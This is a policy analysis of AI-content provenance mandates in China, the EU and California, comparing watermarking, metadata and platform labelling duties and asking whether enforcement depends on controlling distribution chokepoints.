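# Do enforceable AI provenance mandates require central control of distribution channels?

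## What a provenance mandate asks for and where it can be enforced

A provenance mandate is a law that requires AI-generated or AI-altered content to carry a record or sign of its origin. Legislators want such laws because synthetic pictures, voices and video are now easily mistaken for recordings of real events, and people use them for fraud, sexual abuse and political deception. The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1000* (2026), cites a Hong Kong company that lost $25.6 million after a video call in which every participant except the victim was fake.

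Several jurisdictions have passed mandates. China's rules are the oldest of those compared here, and South Korea's took effect in January 2026. California's AI Transparency Act began to apply to AI companies on 2 August 2026. The EU AI Act's marking duty started the same day for new systems. For systems already on the market, it started on 2 December, according to the European Commission's page on its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Some of these laws bind only the companies that build generative tools, while others also bind social networks, sites that host AI models, or the people who post. Enforcement depends on who is bound, because a state can order a company to mark every image it produces, but once the image leaves the company's servers, somebody else decides whether the mark stays on and whether anyone sees it.

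### Five ways to show origin

Signed metadata is a record inside the file that lists, for example, which tool made an image, when, and what edits followed. The tool signs the record cryptographically so that later changes to the record or the picture can be detected. The main open standard comes from C2PA, an industry coalition, which calls its records Content Credentials. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), stresses that a valid signature shows who vouches for the record but does not prove that the picture is true. The main weakness is that ordinary handling can remove or invalidate the record, which is stored beside the picture data. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) lists re-encoding, resizing, screenshots and platforms' upload software among the causes.

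A watermark is part of the content itself. An encoder makes small changes to the pixels or sound that people normally don't notice, and a matching decoder detects them. Many watermarks carry little more than an identifying number that points to a fuller record stored elsewhere, so they can be used to recover signed metadata that a platform has stripped. The provider (the company that develops the AI system and offers it to others) has to embed the watermark before release. It can keep the decoder private, license it to trusted parties such as platforms and journalists, or publish it. Publishing it lets attackers test whether they have removed the watermark. Attackers can also forge a watermark. The Assembly committee describes feeding a real photograph through a generator, which returns it unaltered except for an AI watermark.

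Fingerprints and logs do not alter the file. The provider computes a short code from each image and stores it, perhaps with a log entry for the model and the time. To check a copy later, anyone can compute its code and look for a near match in the provider's registry. This works even on a file that has lost every mark, provided that the provider kept the registry and lets others search it. However, a search produces more false matches as the registry grows. Kazempourradi and colleagues say that a service holding millions of items needs a false-match rate of one in ten million per comparison, or lower. Even at one in ten million, a search through ten million entries would produce one false match on average. Young and colleagues would use fingerprints only for manual forensic work, not for notices to the public.

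Visible or audible labels, such as captions, icons and spoken notices, are the only signs that a viewer can use without software. But they are easy to crop out or paste onto a real photograph. The Assembly committee reproduces another concern from Senator Becker, who wrote the California act, that labels on some content imply that everything without a label is authentic.

Classifiers guess from the content alone whether an item is synthetic. Developers train them on examples of synthetic and camera-made media. They need no cooperation from whoever made the item, so they can be used on content that nobody marked, but they sometimes flag camera-made media as synthetic and sometimes miss synthetic media. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors reach about 95% accuracy on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, and they cite research in which off-the-shelf image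 detectors fell below 70% precision on difficult test sets. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and three allied agencies, in *Content Credentials* (2025), expect detection methods and ways of evading them to keep advancing in response to each other.

### From the model to the viewer

Suppose a developer offers an image model through a website, and a user generates a realistic photograph of a flood that never happened. Marking the image is easiest at this point because one company controls the whole process, and most mandates begin here. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to make outputs machine-readable and detectable as artificial, as far as technically feasible. California requires a hidden disclosure naming the provider and the system, plus a free tool that lets anyone check whether that provider's system made a given file. If the provider licenses its model to another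 company, the contract must require that company to keep the marking function working. California's original act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. The June 2026 version of an amending bill, SB 1000, extended coverage to systems of every size, and CalMatters (2026) reports that the bill became law on 30 September.

The person who requested the picture may also have duties. EU law calls anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority a deployer, unless the use is personal and non-professional. An advertising agency that publishes the flood picture as if it were real would therefore have to label it under Article 50(4), but a teenager who posts it for fun would not.

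The flood picture can also come from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A user can take one from a model-hosting site, delete the code that adds the watermark, and make the picture on a home computer. No company is involved when the picture is made, and the last business a regulator could have reached is the site that supplied the model. From January 2027, California will forbid such sites to knowingly offer a generative system that does not place durable disclosures in its output. A legislature could put a similar duty on app stores, which can refuse to list an app that produces unmarked images.

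Next the user uploads the picture to a platform, meaning a service that distributes content made by others. The platform's software compresses the file, which may discard the signed metadata. From January 2027, the California Legislature's amendments to the *California AI Transparency Act* will require large platforms to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, retain it where technically feasible, and show it to users. Consumer Reports, in *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law*, lists social media, mass messaging services and search engines among the covered platforms. India's 2025 draft rules went further and would have required large social media services to ask uploaders whether their content was synthetic, then check the answer by technical means.

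The viewer, at the end of the chain, may or may not see a label. A viewer who is already suspicious can save the file and run it through a checking tool. Few laws bind viewers, but China's prohibits individuals as well as organisations from deleting, altering or concealing labels. Camera makers are outside the chain, but from 2028 California will require them to give users the option of marking real photographs and recordings as real.

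### Chokepoints

A regulator cannot watch everyone who makes an image, so it looks for a place that most images pass through. *Strangling the Internet*, an essay in the magazine Limn, defines a chokepoint as a narrow corridor that restricts flow, and argues that every networked system has at least one, even the internet, which seems distributed. For a provenance mandate, a chokepoint is a link that carries enough of the content for a rule applied there to reach most of it.

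The legal version of the idea predates the web. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used "gatekeeper liability" for the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to sign a fraudulent client's books. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for such liability. First, the misconduct should be serious, and of a kind that practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter. Second, private incentives to prevent it should be missing or too weak. Third, the gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has in the market. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

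Provenance rules are relatively easy to enforce where a mark exists, because a platform only has to run a decoder, while a website policing defamation has to judge whether a statement is true. Reliability is a much bigger problem, because someone who wants an unmarked picture can leave a compliant AI service for an open-weight model. Zittrain describes an earlier case of the same problem. After the US Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster in 2005, the company closed, but its software kept working on users' computers. He predicted that as central services disappeared, those seeking control would turn to software developers. Duties on model developers and model-hosting sites fit that prediction fairly well.

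Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu made the broader case for chokepoints in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), arguing that states still govern the internet by coercing intermediaries within their borders. They rejected the objection that skilled users get around such controls, writing that "governmental controls need not be perfect to be effective". Movius (2007), in a review of the book, countered that the users who escape may be exactly the ones who matter. Both can be right about provenance, depending on what the mandate is for. Some leakage does little harm if the aim is for most AI content to arrive with its origin shown, but it is a serious problem if the aim is to expose a determined forger. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Goldsmith still described states as increasingly effective at imposing their own values on the internet.

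A state can control a chokepoint without a statute. Tusikov, in *Chokepoints*, studied eight agreements from 2010 to 2013 under which advertising, domain-name, marketplace, payment and search companies acted against sellers of counterfeit goods. The agreements were nominally voluntary, but she found that officials had used varying degrees of coercion to obtain them. Bannerman (2019), in a review of *Chokepoints*, highlights the payment companies, which dropped their reluctance after the City of London Police threatened them with money-laundering charges. So a state that imposes no legal duties on platforms may still have considerable influence over distribution, with less accountability than under a statute.

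Adding gatekeepers does not automatically close the gaps. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, points out that the lawyers, banks and accountants on a large transaction interact in ways that can leave gaps between them. California's legislation created such a gap. Its first act required AI companies to mark content but did not require a common standard, and its second required platforms to read marks only if they follow one. According to Becker, a company could have complied by using a format that no platform would read.

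### Four degrees of control

Central control of distribution means the power of a state, or of a few firms acting for it, to set the terms on which content or tools may circulate. It is more useful to distinguish four arrangements, which require quite different things of a state, than to treat central control as something a country either has or lacks, as people debating provenance mandates often do.

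A toolmaker-only mandate binds the companies that build and offer generative systems and does not regulate distribution. The state needs enough leverage over those companies to impose fines that deter them. The EU's marking duty works this way, with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, though a separate duty on deployers extends the AI Act somewhat beyond toolmakers.

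A mandate can also place limited duties on large platforms, requiring them to keep provenance marks and show them. California's 2027 rules are the clearest case. Such a platform is not quite a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, because the law does not require it to withhold any picture, marked or unmarked. The state controls how a few large companies handle information about origin, but not which pictures circulate.

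A much more demanding kind of mandate places duties at every link in the distribution chain, on model developers, app stores, platforms and users, and backs them with state licensing. China is the main example. The state can withdraw a company's permission to operate if it fails to meet its duties, which gives platforms a reason to inspect, label or hold back content that arrives without a provenance mark.

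User identification, in which the law ties an account, a signature or a file to a verified person, is a separate power that can accompany any of the other three. Marking does not require it, since a mark can identify the tool without identifying the user. California's original act explicitly separated "system provenance data", which cannot reasonably be associated with a particular user, from "personal provenance data", which can. A state could also require verified accounts for everyone without requiring watermarks.

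### Measuring coverage

How much each arrangement achieves depends on what reaches the viewer. Coverage is the share of AI-generated items that arrive with their origin shown, and it is the product of three shares:

Coverage = g × s × r

Here g is the share of items that carry a mark when made, s is the share of those marks that survive distribution, and r is the share of surviving marks that a platform reads and shows. Toolmakers mostly determine g, while platforms strongly influence s and almost entirely determine r. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the formula behaves.

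| Case | g | s | r | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | about 10% |
| Every toolmaker marks, platforms unchanged | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Platforms keep and show marks, toolmakers unchanged | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 57% |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% |

Because the shares multiply, coverage can never exceed the smallest of them. In the starting case, perfect compliance by toolmakers adds less than five percentage points, since platforms still lose or ignore most marks. Better handling by platforms, with s and r both raised to 0.9, adds about 46 points, but coverage from marks cannot pass 70% unless g also rises. Even with that improvement, 37% of items arrive unmarked, 30% because they never had a mark and 7% because they lost it on the way. About 6% more arrive with an intact mark that platforms don't show.

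The formula counts every item equally, regardless of how harmful it is or how many people see it. This matters because the unmarked items are not a random sample. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no disclosure, which would put much of the most harmful material in the 30% that never had a mark. Classifiers could find some of it, but they would also flag some real photographs as AI-generated, and the coverage figure does not include those errors.

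## The case for duties at every link: China's labelling rules

China's rules impose duties on everyone who handles AI-generated content on its way to a viewer: the company that runs the generator, the app store that offers it, the person who posts the result and the platform that carries it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the current rules with three other agencies in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September that year. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, provides an English text of these Labelling Measures, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

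The argument for giving every link a duty starts from the fact that marks are easily lost. If only toolmakers have duties, a regulator who finds an unmarked fake can do little once the toolmaker shows that it marked the file. Under the Chinese rules, the regulator can also ask why the uploader did not declare the file as AI-generated and why the platform did not notice it.

Chinese officials defend the rules as a way to trace content and assign responsibility. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translates a question-and-answer session in which a CAC official said that the Measures address what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. The official wanted security management to extend from generation to dissemination. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political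 Science and Law, said that the drafters gave considerable attention to what a platform should do when content that needs a label arrives without one. Wu Shenkuo of Beijing Normal University called the result a closed loop of accountability from developers to users to platforms.

*China advances end-to-end governance of AI-generated content* (Jin Xin, 2025) reports a similar view from Jin Bo, deputy director of a research institute at the Ministry of Public Security. Jin Bo stressed that the rules now also specify obligations for app stores and auxiliary services, and so cover the creation, modification and spread of content.

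None of these people claimed that a narrower mandate would be unenforceable. Jin Bo presented labelling as an international norm and treated the weight of platform duties as varying by country. The best support for the stronger claim, that a mandate binds only when distributors also answer to the regulator, is a technical choice by the CAC. The CAC official explained that watermarks in media files and hidden marks in text remain technically difficult or might raise companies' costs, so the Measures encourage watermarks without requiring them. The compulsory hidden mark is metadata, which is cheap to add but can be removed by taking a screenshot. Because the mark is so easily lost, the scheme needs someone further down the chain to replace it.

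### From the 2019 video rules to a national standard

*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, by the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), traces the system through several layers of regulation, most of which still apply. In 2019, the CAC and the national culture and broadcasting authorities began by requiring a prominent label on inauthentic audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality, but they did not define "prominent". They were concerned about more than the deception of individual viewers. The CAC (2019) explained that people could use deepfakes to endanger national security and disrupt social stability, and it listed political risks alongside risks to public safety.

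Rules on recommendation algorithms, issued in 2021 and in force from March 2022, moved some of the burden to platforms. A service that discovers unlabelled synthetic content must label it before transmitting it further.

The 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, extended labelling to text, images and virtual scenes. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for generating or editing content with deep learning and related techniques. The provisions tie labelling closely to control of content. In AGORA's English text, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), they also oblige providers to keep to the "correct political direction" and to review both what users enter and what the system produces.

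The 2025 Labelling Measures supply the detail that those provisions lacked. They came with GB 45438-2025, which OCPL calls China's first mandatory national standard on AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which translates the standard in full, such standards have almost the authority of law and are often more useful to compliance staff than the law itself. MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) reports that, days before the Measures took effect, the standards body TC260 added six practice guidelines covering metadata formats, metadata security and a framework for detection.

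### What the AI service must do

A provider's obligations begin before launch. Under the 2022 provisions, services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must file with the authorities and carry out security assessments of new products and functions. OCPL describes filing as compulsory for any public-facing AI service, which suggests that regulators read the phrase broadly. The Labelling Measures require providers to submit material on their labelling in these procedures, so the regulator can examine a service's labels before the public uses the service.

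Once the service is running, it must put a visible label on content that might confuse or mislead the public. The 2022 provisions list synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, realistic immersive scenes, and chatbots and writing tools that imitate people, along with any other service that generates or significantly alters content. OCPL points out that the rules do not clearly define confusion, but the last category is so broad that the list leaves little out.

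The national standard sets the form of the label. On an image, the label must include "AI" or its Chinese equivalent and a term for generation or synthesis. It must sit at an edge or corner, with characters at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side. A video must show the same notice at the start for at least two seconds. An audio clip can carry either a spoken notice or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". For text, a small raised "AI" at the beginning or end is enough. If the service lets users download or export the content, the file must contain the label too.

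Hidden metadata is compulsory whether or not anyone might be confused. The provider writes a field whose name includes "AIGC", short for AI-generated content, into the file. The standard prescribes these entries:

| Entry | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, 3 if someone suspects it |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the AI service |
| ProduceID | The AI service's unique number for the item |
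| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the item |
| ReservedCode1 and ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the AI service and the platform |

Zhang Zhen, an engineer at China's national computer emergency response centre, told Jin Xin that these fields should keep content traceable throughout its life. None of them includes the user's name, but providers must separately verify users' identities and keep logs.

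The standard does not require a signature, which weakens the record. It reserves an entry for one and gives an example, but a provider that leaves the entry blank still complies, and anyone with a metadata editor could then change the company name without leaving a trace. The standard also allows only one such record per file, with a single entry for the platform, so it seems designed to name the maker and one distributor rather than every service that a video has passed through.

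Some users have good reasons to want an image without a visible label. OCPL gives the example of an artist who is willing to disclose the use of AI but does not want a caption across the work. Article 9 of the Measures lets a provider supply content without a visible label at the user's request. The provider must first state clearly in its service agreement that the user is responsible for labelling the content, and must keep a record of the transaction. The metadata stays in the file, and the CAC official said that the user must declare the content and add a visible label before releasing it to the public.

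### App stores, uploaders and platforms

An app store must ask every developer whether their app offers generative AI. If it does, the store must check the developer's labelling materials before listing the app. The 2022 provisions also require stores to check filings and security assessments, and to refuse, suspend or remove services that break the rules. The Measures require stores to check labelling documents but not to generate sample images and look for the marks.

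Stores have since tightened their checks. A July 2026 CAC statement, carried in Phoenix News's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission Special Campaign* (2026), credits Huawei's store with a dedicated review of generative AI filing and labelling. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse, removes 5.6 million pieces of unlawful* (2026), the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo now vet developers more strictly, including by rechecking apps they had already listed.

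Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The duty arises from posting, so it applies whether a picture came from a filed Chinese service, a foreign website or an open-weight model on a home computer. The Measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, or to supply tools or services for doing so. The 2022 provisions banned removal by technical means without mentioning motive. The Measures added the word "maliciously", so they appear not to cover a person who loses the metadata by taking a screenshot.

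Platforms have the most complicated task, because they must deal with whatever the others have missed. Article 6 requires them to look for metadata in each file, to offer uploaders a way to declare AI content, and to remind uploaders to use it. The notice they show depends on the evidence:

| Category | What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Metadata identifying the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
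| Declared | No such metadata, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Suspected | No such metadata and no declaration, but a visible label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

In all three cases the platform must also write its own name or code, an item number and the content's status into the metadata. The status follows the same three categories, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. A platform that detects a file whose mark has been removed therefore adds a new one.

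When an uploader declares that a video is synthetic, the platform labels it only as one that "may be" synthetic, presumably because it cannot check the declaration and people sometimes mislabel real footage. The wording also lets platforms act on weak evidence without stating as fact that a video is synthetic.

Article 6 requires a notice, not removal, but platforms can impose stricter penalties under their own rules. Jin Xin describes a knowledge-sharing site that, months before the Measures took effect, put a "Suspected AI-Generated Content" notice on a film review and promoted it much less in users' feeds. The site's spokesperson said that undeclared AI posts could also lead to account suspension.

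*Compulsory Labelling of AI Content Draws a Red Line for Technological Innovation* (2026) reports that from 14 June 2026, following more detailed CAC requirements, the major short-video platforms made an AI tag compulsory for AI content and stopped distributing videos without proper labels. The notice must appear within the first three seconds and measure at least 5% of the frame's width. Zhang Xiaowen, who wrote the piece as a commentator for a state-run news site, calls the change a move from punishing afterwards to blocking beforehand. It also considerably extends control over distribution, since the platform now decides whether an unlabelled video circulates at all. However, a platform can refuse undeclared AI content only if it recognises the content as AI-generated.

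### Penalties and newer rules

The Labelling Measures contain no scale of fines. The internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities handle violations by applying other laws. Under the 2022 provisions, regulators who find a serious security risk can tell a provider to stop registering users or suspend services.

Xinhuanet's *CAC Publishes Recent Typical Enforcement Cases in Cybersecurity and Other Fields* (2026) describes a Sichuan company that offered AI chat and image generation through a mini-program, a small app inside the messaging service WeChat. The company put no visible labels on its output or exported files, wrote no metadata and had not met the security assessment requirements. Regulators cited the 2022 provisions, the Labelling Measures and the assessment rules, and ordered the mini-program offline. The CAC reported no fine in this case, though it reported several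 against other companies for data and security failures. For a small developer, losing access to WeChat's users may well be a heavier penalty than a fine, and the regulator can impose it without calculating the developer's revenue.

Fines may matter more in future. The Library of Congress's *China* (2026) reports that an amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, with higher fines for breaches of cybersecurity obligations and a new article on AI. The Measures name that law as one of their legal bases, but the higher fines would apply to labelling failures only if regulators treat those failures as breaches of the law's cybersecurity obligations.

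Regulators have also begun to include labelling requirements in rules for particular industries. Hong Kong China News Agency's *New Rules in China from September* (2026) describes new regulations for micro-dramas, which are series of very short episodes made mainly for phones. Since 1 September 2026, every episode of a micro-drama made with AI must carry a notice in a prominent place. The regulations also sort micro-dramas by budget and subject matter and place them under a system of filing and distribution permits.

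### A video that arrives with nothing

Suppose someone uses a filed Chinese service to make a video of a bridge collapsing. The service writes the metadata and puts a caption in the opening frames. The user plays the video, records the screen, crops out the caption and uploads the recording without declaring that it is AI-generated.

The platform first checks the file for metadata and finds none, because the screen recorder created a new file. It then looks for a declaration, finds none, and has to rely on detection. The software may find a fragment of the caption that survived the crop, or a classifier may detect traces of generation in the picture. If either happens, the platform shows a "suspected" notice beside the video and writes the value 3 into the metadata, with its own name and an item number. A short-video service that follows the June 2026 requirements might refuse the video instead.

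If another user downloads the labelled copy and posts it elsewhere, the next platform can read the label. The Measures do not specify which notice that platform should show for a file that an earlier platform only suspected was AI-generated, though the natural reading is that it should repeat the "suspected" notice. The original uploader has broken the duty to declare and probably also the ban on malicious removal of labels.

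If detection finds nothing, the video circulates without a label, like any other recording, despite the maker's duty, the uploader's duty and the platform's check. The authorities can still punish the uploader if someone later identifies the video as AI-generated.

### How one link covers for another

The earlier coverage formula assumed that viewers depend on marks alone. The Chinese design adds other routes to a label, so an item goes unlabelled only if all of them fail. If platforms show a notice whenever they have grounds for one, then

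Coverage = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − u)(1 − d)

Here m is the share of AI-generated items that reach the platform with a readable mark, u is the share of unmarked items that uploaders declare, and d is the share of the remaining items that the platform detects.

In the earlier illustration, toolmakers mark 70% of items and 30% of those marks survive, so m is 0.21. Even if platforms displayed every surviving mark, coverage would be only 21%. If uploaders also declare 30% of the unmarked items and platforms detect half of the rest, coverage rises to about 72%, so three unreliable checks can together catch most items. The inputs are again invented, and the total counts a "suspected" notice as equal to a definite one, but the calculation explains why the drafters cared so much about files that arrive without labels.

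The backup check by platforms also covers people who switch to an open-weight model to avoid marking. They still have to post the result to reach a large audience, and in China they will usually be posting to a platform with a legal duty to look for AI-generated content.

A determined forger's video is much less likely to be labelled. The forger strips the mark and declares nothing, so m and u are both zero and the chance of a label is d, for which the rules set no minimum. OCPL observes that the national standard gives exact dimensions for labels but no required accuracy for detection, and that the official guidance on detection is vague and not binding. A platform under pressure can raise d by putting "suspected" notices on more videos, but it will then put more of them on real camera footage, and the Measures set no limit on that error either.

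## The case for marking at the source: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI to mark the content it produces, and professionals who use their tools to label some of it. It places few duties on the services that carry the content. One argument for this division is that providers know which files their own systems made or altered, while a Chinese platform has to guess whether an unmarked video is synthetic.

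Marking at the source has practical advantages too. A regulator can find the companies that sell AI generators much more easily than the people who post pictures, and those companies risk losing European customers if they don't comply. A mark inside the file can also stay with it when someone shares it by email or on a small forum, which a rule for large platforms would not cover. Marking at the source also gives platforms no new legal reason to inspect, demote or remove lawful posts.

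The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe the obligations as a way to reduce deception, impersonation and fraud by letting people recognise AI content when they meet it, which is a more ambitious goal than getting files marked.

### What providers and deployers must do

The marking duty in Article 50(2) covers synthetic images, video, audio and text. Providers' methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Roughly, effective means that people can obtain and understand the result, interoperable means that detection works across different companies' systems, robust means that marks survive handling and attack, and reliable means that errors are rare. Providers must meet these requirements only as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

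The duty applies from the moment a system goes on the market, wherever the provider is based. A company that retrains another firm's generator and offers it under its own name also becomes a provider. The duty does not cover standard editing or source code.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, "existing" includes things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of a flood that never happened can qualify. People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. Works that are evidently artistic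 or satirical need only a disclosure that does not spoil them. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

An influencer who regularly earns money from posts counts as a deployer, but a company that orders an advertisement from an agency and has no say in how the agency uses AI does not. Garina (2026) suggested in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the draft guidelines might require private individuals to disclose deepfakes on matters of public interest. The exempt uses in the final guidelines include deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media, though the provider must still mark the file.

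Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published nine days before both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking. Deployers got no grace period, so from August an advertising agency had to label its deepfakes even if its software did not yet mark them.

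### The Code of Practice

Article 50 does not name a marking technology. Details on marking are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which six independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged the Code adequate, so companies that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance. But a regulator can still find a signatory in breach, because signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

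Signatories must normally apply two marks, since no single technique yet meets all four requirements. The first is digitally signed metadata that records whether AI generated or altered the content, with a time stamp where possible. The second is an imperceptible watermark, which may survive a screenshot that discards the metadata but is much easier to forge than the digital signature. The European Commission's text allows a company to use a single technique if it can prove that the technique performs as well as the two marks together.

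The Code requires the signature and the watermark, which China's standard leaves optional. Unlike China's standard, it does not require item numbers. It only encourages providers to name themselves and their system, although the certificate behind a signature will often identify the company. European marks should therefore be harder to strip or forge, but they may be less useful to an investigator tracing a particular file.

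A signatory may also choose to supplement the marks with fingerprints or logs of its outputs, but it must give users control over what it stores and for how long. The drafters added that this measure creates no general commitment to log prompts or monitor users.

The rules on removing marks are modest. A signatory's own tools must, where feasible, preserve recognisable metadata on any file users put into them. Its terms of use must forbid deliberate removal of metadata, and it may not offer tools for defeating marks. For open-source systems, a note in the documentation is enough. The drafters conceded that "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed".

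Signatories must also provide a free tool that detects their marks, and must open it to the public if the public may see the content. Signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the tool is expensive to run, but journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and authorities always get unlimited free access. The tool must delete a submitted file as soon as the check is done. If a company closes, it must give its detector to the authorities so that they can still check old content.

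A free tool doesn't much help someone who doesn't know which generator to suspect. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, points out that anyone checking for watermarks currently has to try each system in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this. They can adopt a common interface that sends each query to the right detector, place a publicly readable signpost to the right detector in the content, run a shared detector, or devise something comparable.

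The Code sets no minimum proportion of marks that must survive handling. It lists what signatories should test for, including compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, and deliberate attacks. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies measure their performance with internal tests and industry practice. It would have been difficult to set a sensible threshold before anyone had agreed how to measure performance. Regulators can demand the documentation and access to the tools, but if they find that a company's watermark often fails, they have no agreed figure to hold the company to.

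### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, which means that 56 had signed both. The deployers include Lufthansa, the advertising group Dentsu, the National Bank of Romania and several Baltic and Greek news sites. Most of the best-known AI developers have signed as providers, but several large image, video and social media companies appear in neither list:

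| Field | Signed as providers | Absent from both lists |
|---|---|---|
| General AI and images | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Getty Images | Midjourney, Stability AI, Adobe, Amazon, Apple |
| Video and voice | Synthesia, Resemble.ai | Runway, ElevenLabs |
| Social media | Meta | TikTok and its owner ByteDance, X, Snap |

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot on X, is absent as well.

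A company that has not signed is not necessarily breaking the law. Adobe, for example, was a founding member of C2PA. Article 50 applies equally to non-signatories, but they have to demonstrate compliance another way and may receive more requests for information.

The absences could still weaken detection. The February deadline comes from the Code, so non-signatories are bound only by the Act's general interoperability requirement. A shared checking tool built by the signatories might therefore detect no mark in a Midjourney picture, and the user could wrongly conclude that the picture is real.

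### Why a platform is not a deployer

The EU differs most sharply from China over platforms. Under the Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026, a platform that only disseminates other people's content is not a deployer and has no liability under the AI Act, even if it chooses which posts to recommend. A deployer has authority over an AI system, meaning that it decides to use the system and how to use it, and the platform makes no such decision. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to keep marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but does not require them to.

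The Code takes the same approach, even for signatories that run platforms. Meta has committed to marking what its own generators produce, but not to keeping another company's metadata on pictures that people upload to Instagram.

This reading could change because the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. In a commentary on the May draft, Conventus Law described mere distribution as outside the regime "for now".

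Deployers can sometimes control distribution by contract. The Commission expects deployers with complicated distribution chains to take proportionate steps to make sure their labels reach the audience, such as agreeing terms with distributors. That could work well for an advertiser buying time from a broadcaster. It is much less realistic for a small business posting on a social network, because the business has to accept the network's standard terms.

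A similar gap exists at the other end of the chain. Open-source AI systems have no exemption from Article 50, but the Commission does not treat a model on its own as a system. A developer who only publishes a model's weights is therefore encouraged, but not required, to build marking in. A company that turns the weights into an app and offers it to others must mark the output. But if someone runs the weights at home for personal use, possibly nobody has a duty to mark the output. Article 50 has no equivalent to California's rule for model-hosting sites, which is aimed at this gap.

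The fake video of a collapsing bridge would therefore be treated differently in Europe. Suppose the generator's provider follows the Code, and a private user records the screen and posts the recording. The recording lacks the original metadata, but the watermark may well survive, because signatories must design their marks to withstand screen recording. The user has no duty to add a label, and the platform has no duty under the AI Act to look for the watermark, so the video may play without a notice. Viewers learn where it came from only if they become suspicious and run it through a checking tool.

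In the coverage formula, a good watermark can raise s, the share of marks that survive, without help from platforms, but it does not affect r, the share of surviving marks that platforms read and show. Suppose every generator marks its output, 80% of marks survive, platforms show none of them, and one viewer in fifty uses a checking tool. Viewers would then learn the origin in 1.6% of cases. If platforms read and showed 90% of the surviving marks, coverage would be 72%. The inputs are invented, but the result would be similar for any plausible share of viewers who check.

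### What the Digital Services Act adds

Large platforms do have relevant duties under another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022. The DSA has special rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Every year, each company must assess the systemic risks its service creates, including risks to elections and public debate. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Independent auditors check compliance, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's percentage for marking failures.

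Article 35(1) of the DSA lists eleven kinds of measure. Under the last, point (k), a platform would prominently mark generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic, and would give users an easy way to indicate them. This is fairly close to what China's Labelling Measures require of platforms. It also fills some of the AI Act's gaps, since it applies to a private person's deepfake as well as an advertiser's, and to TikTok and X even though neither has signed the Code.

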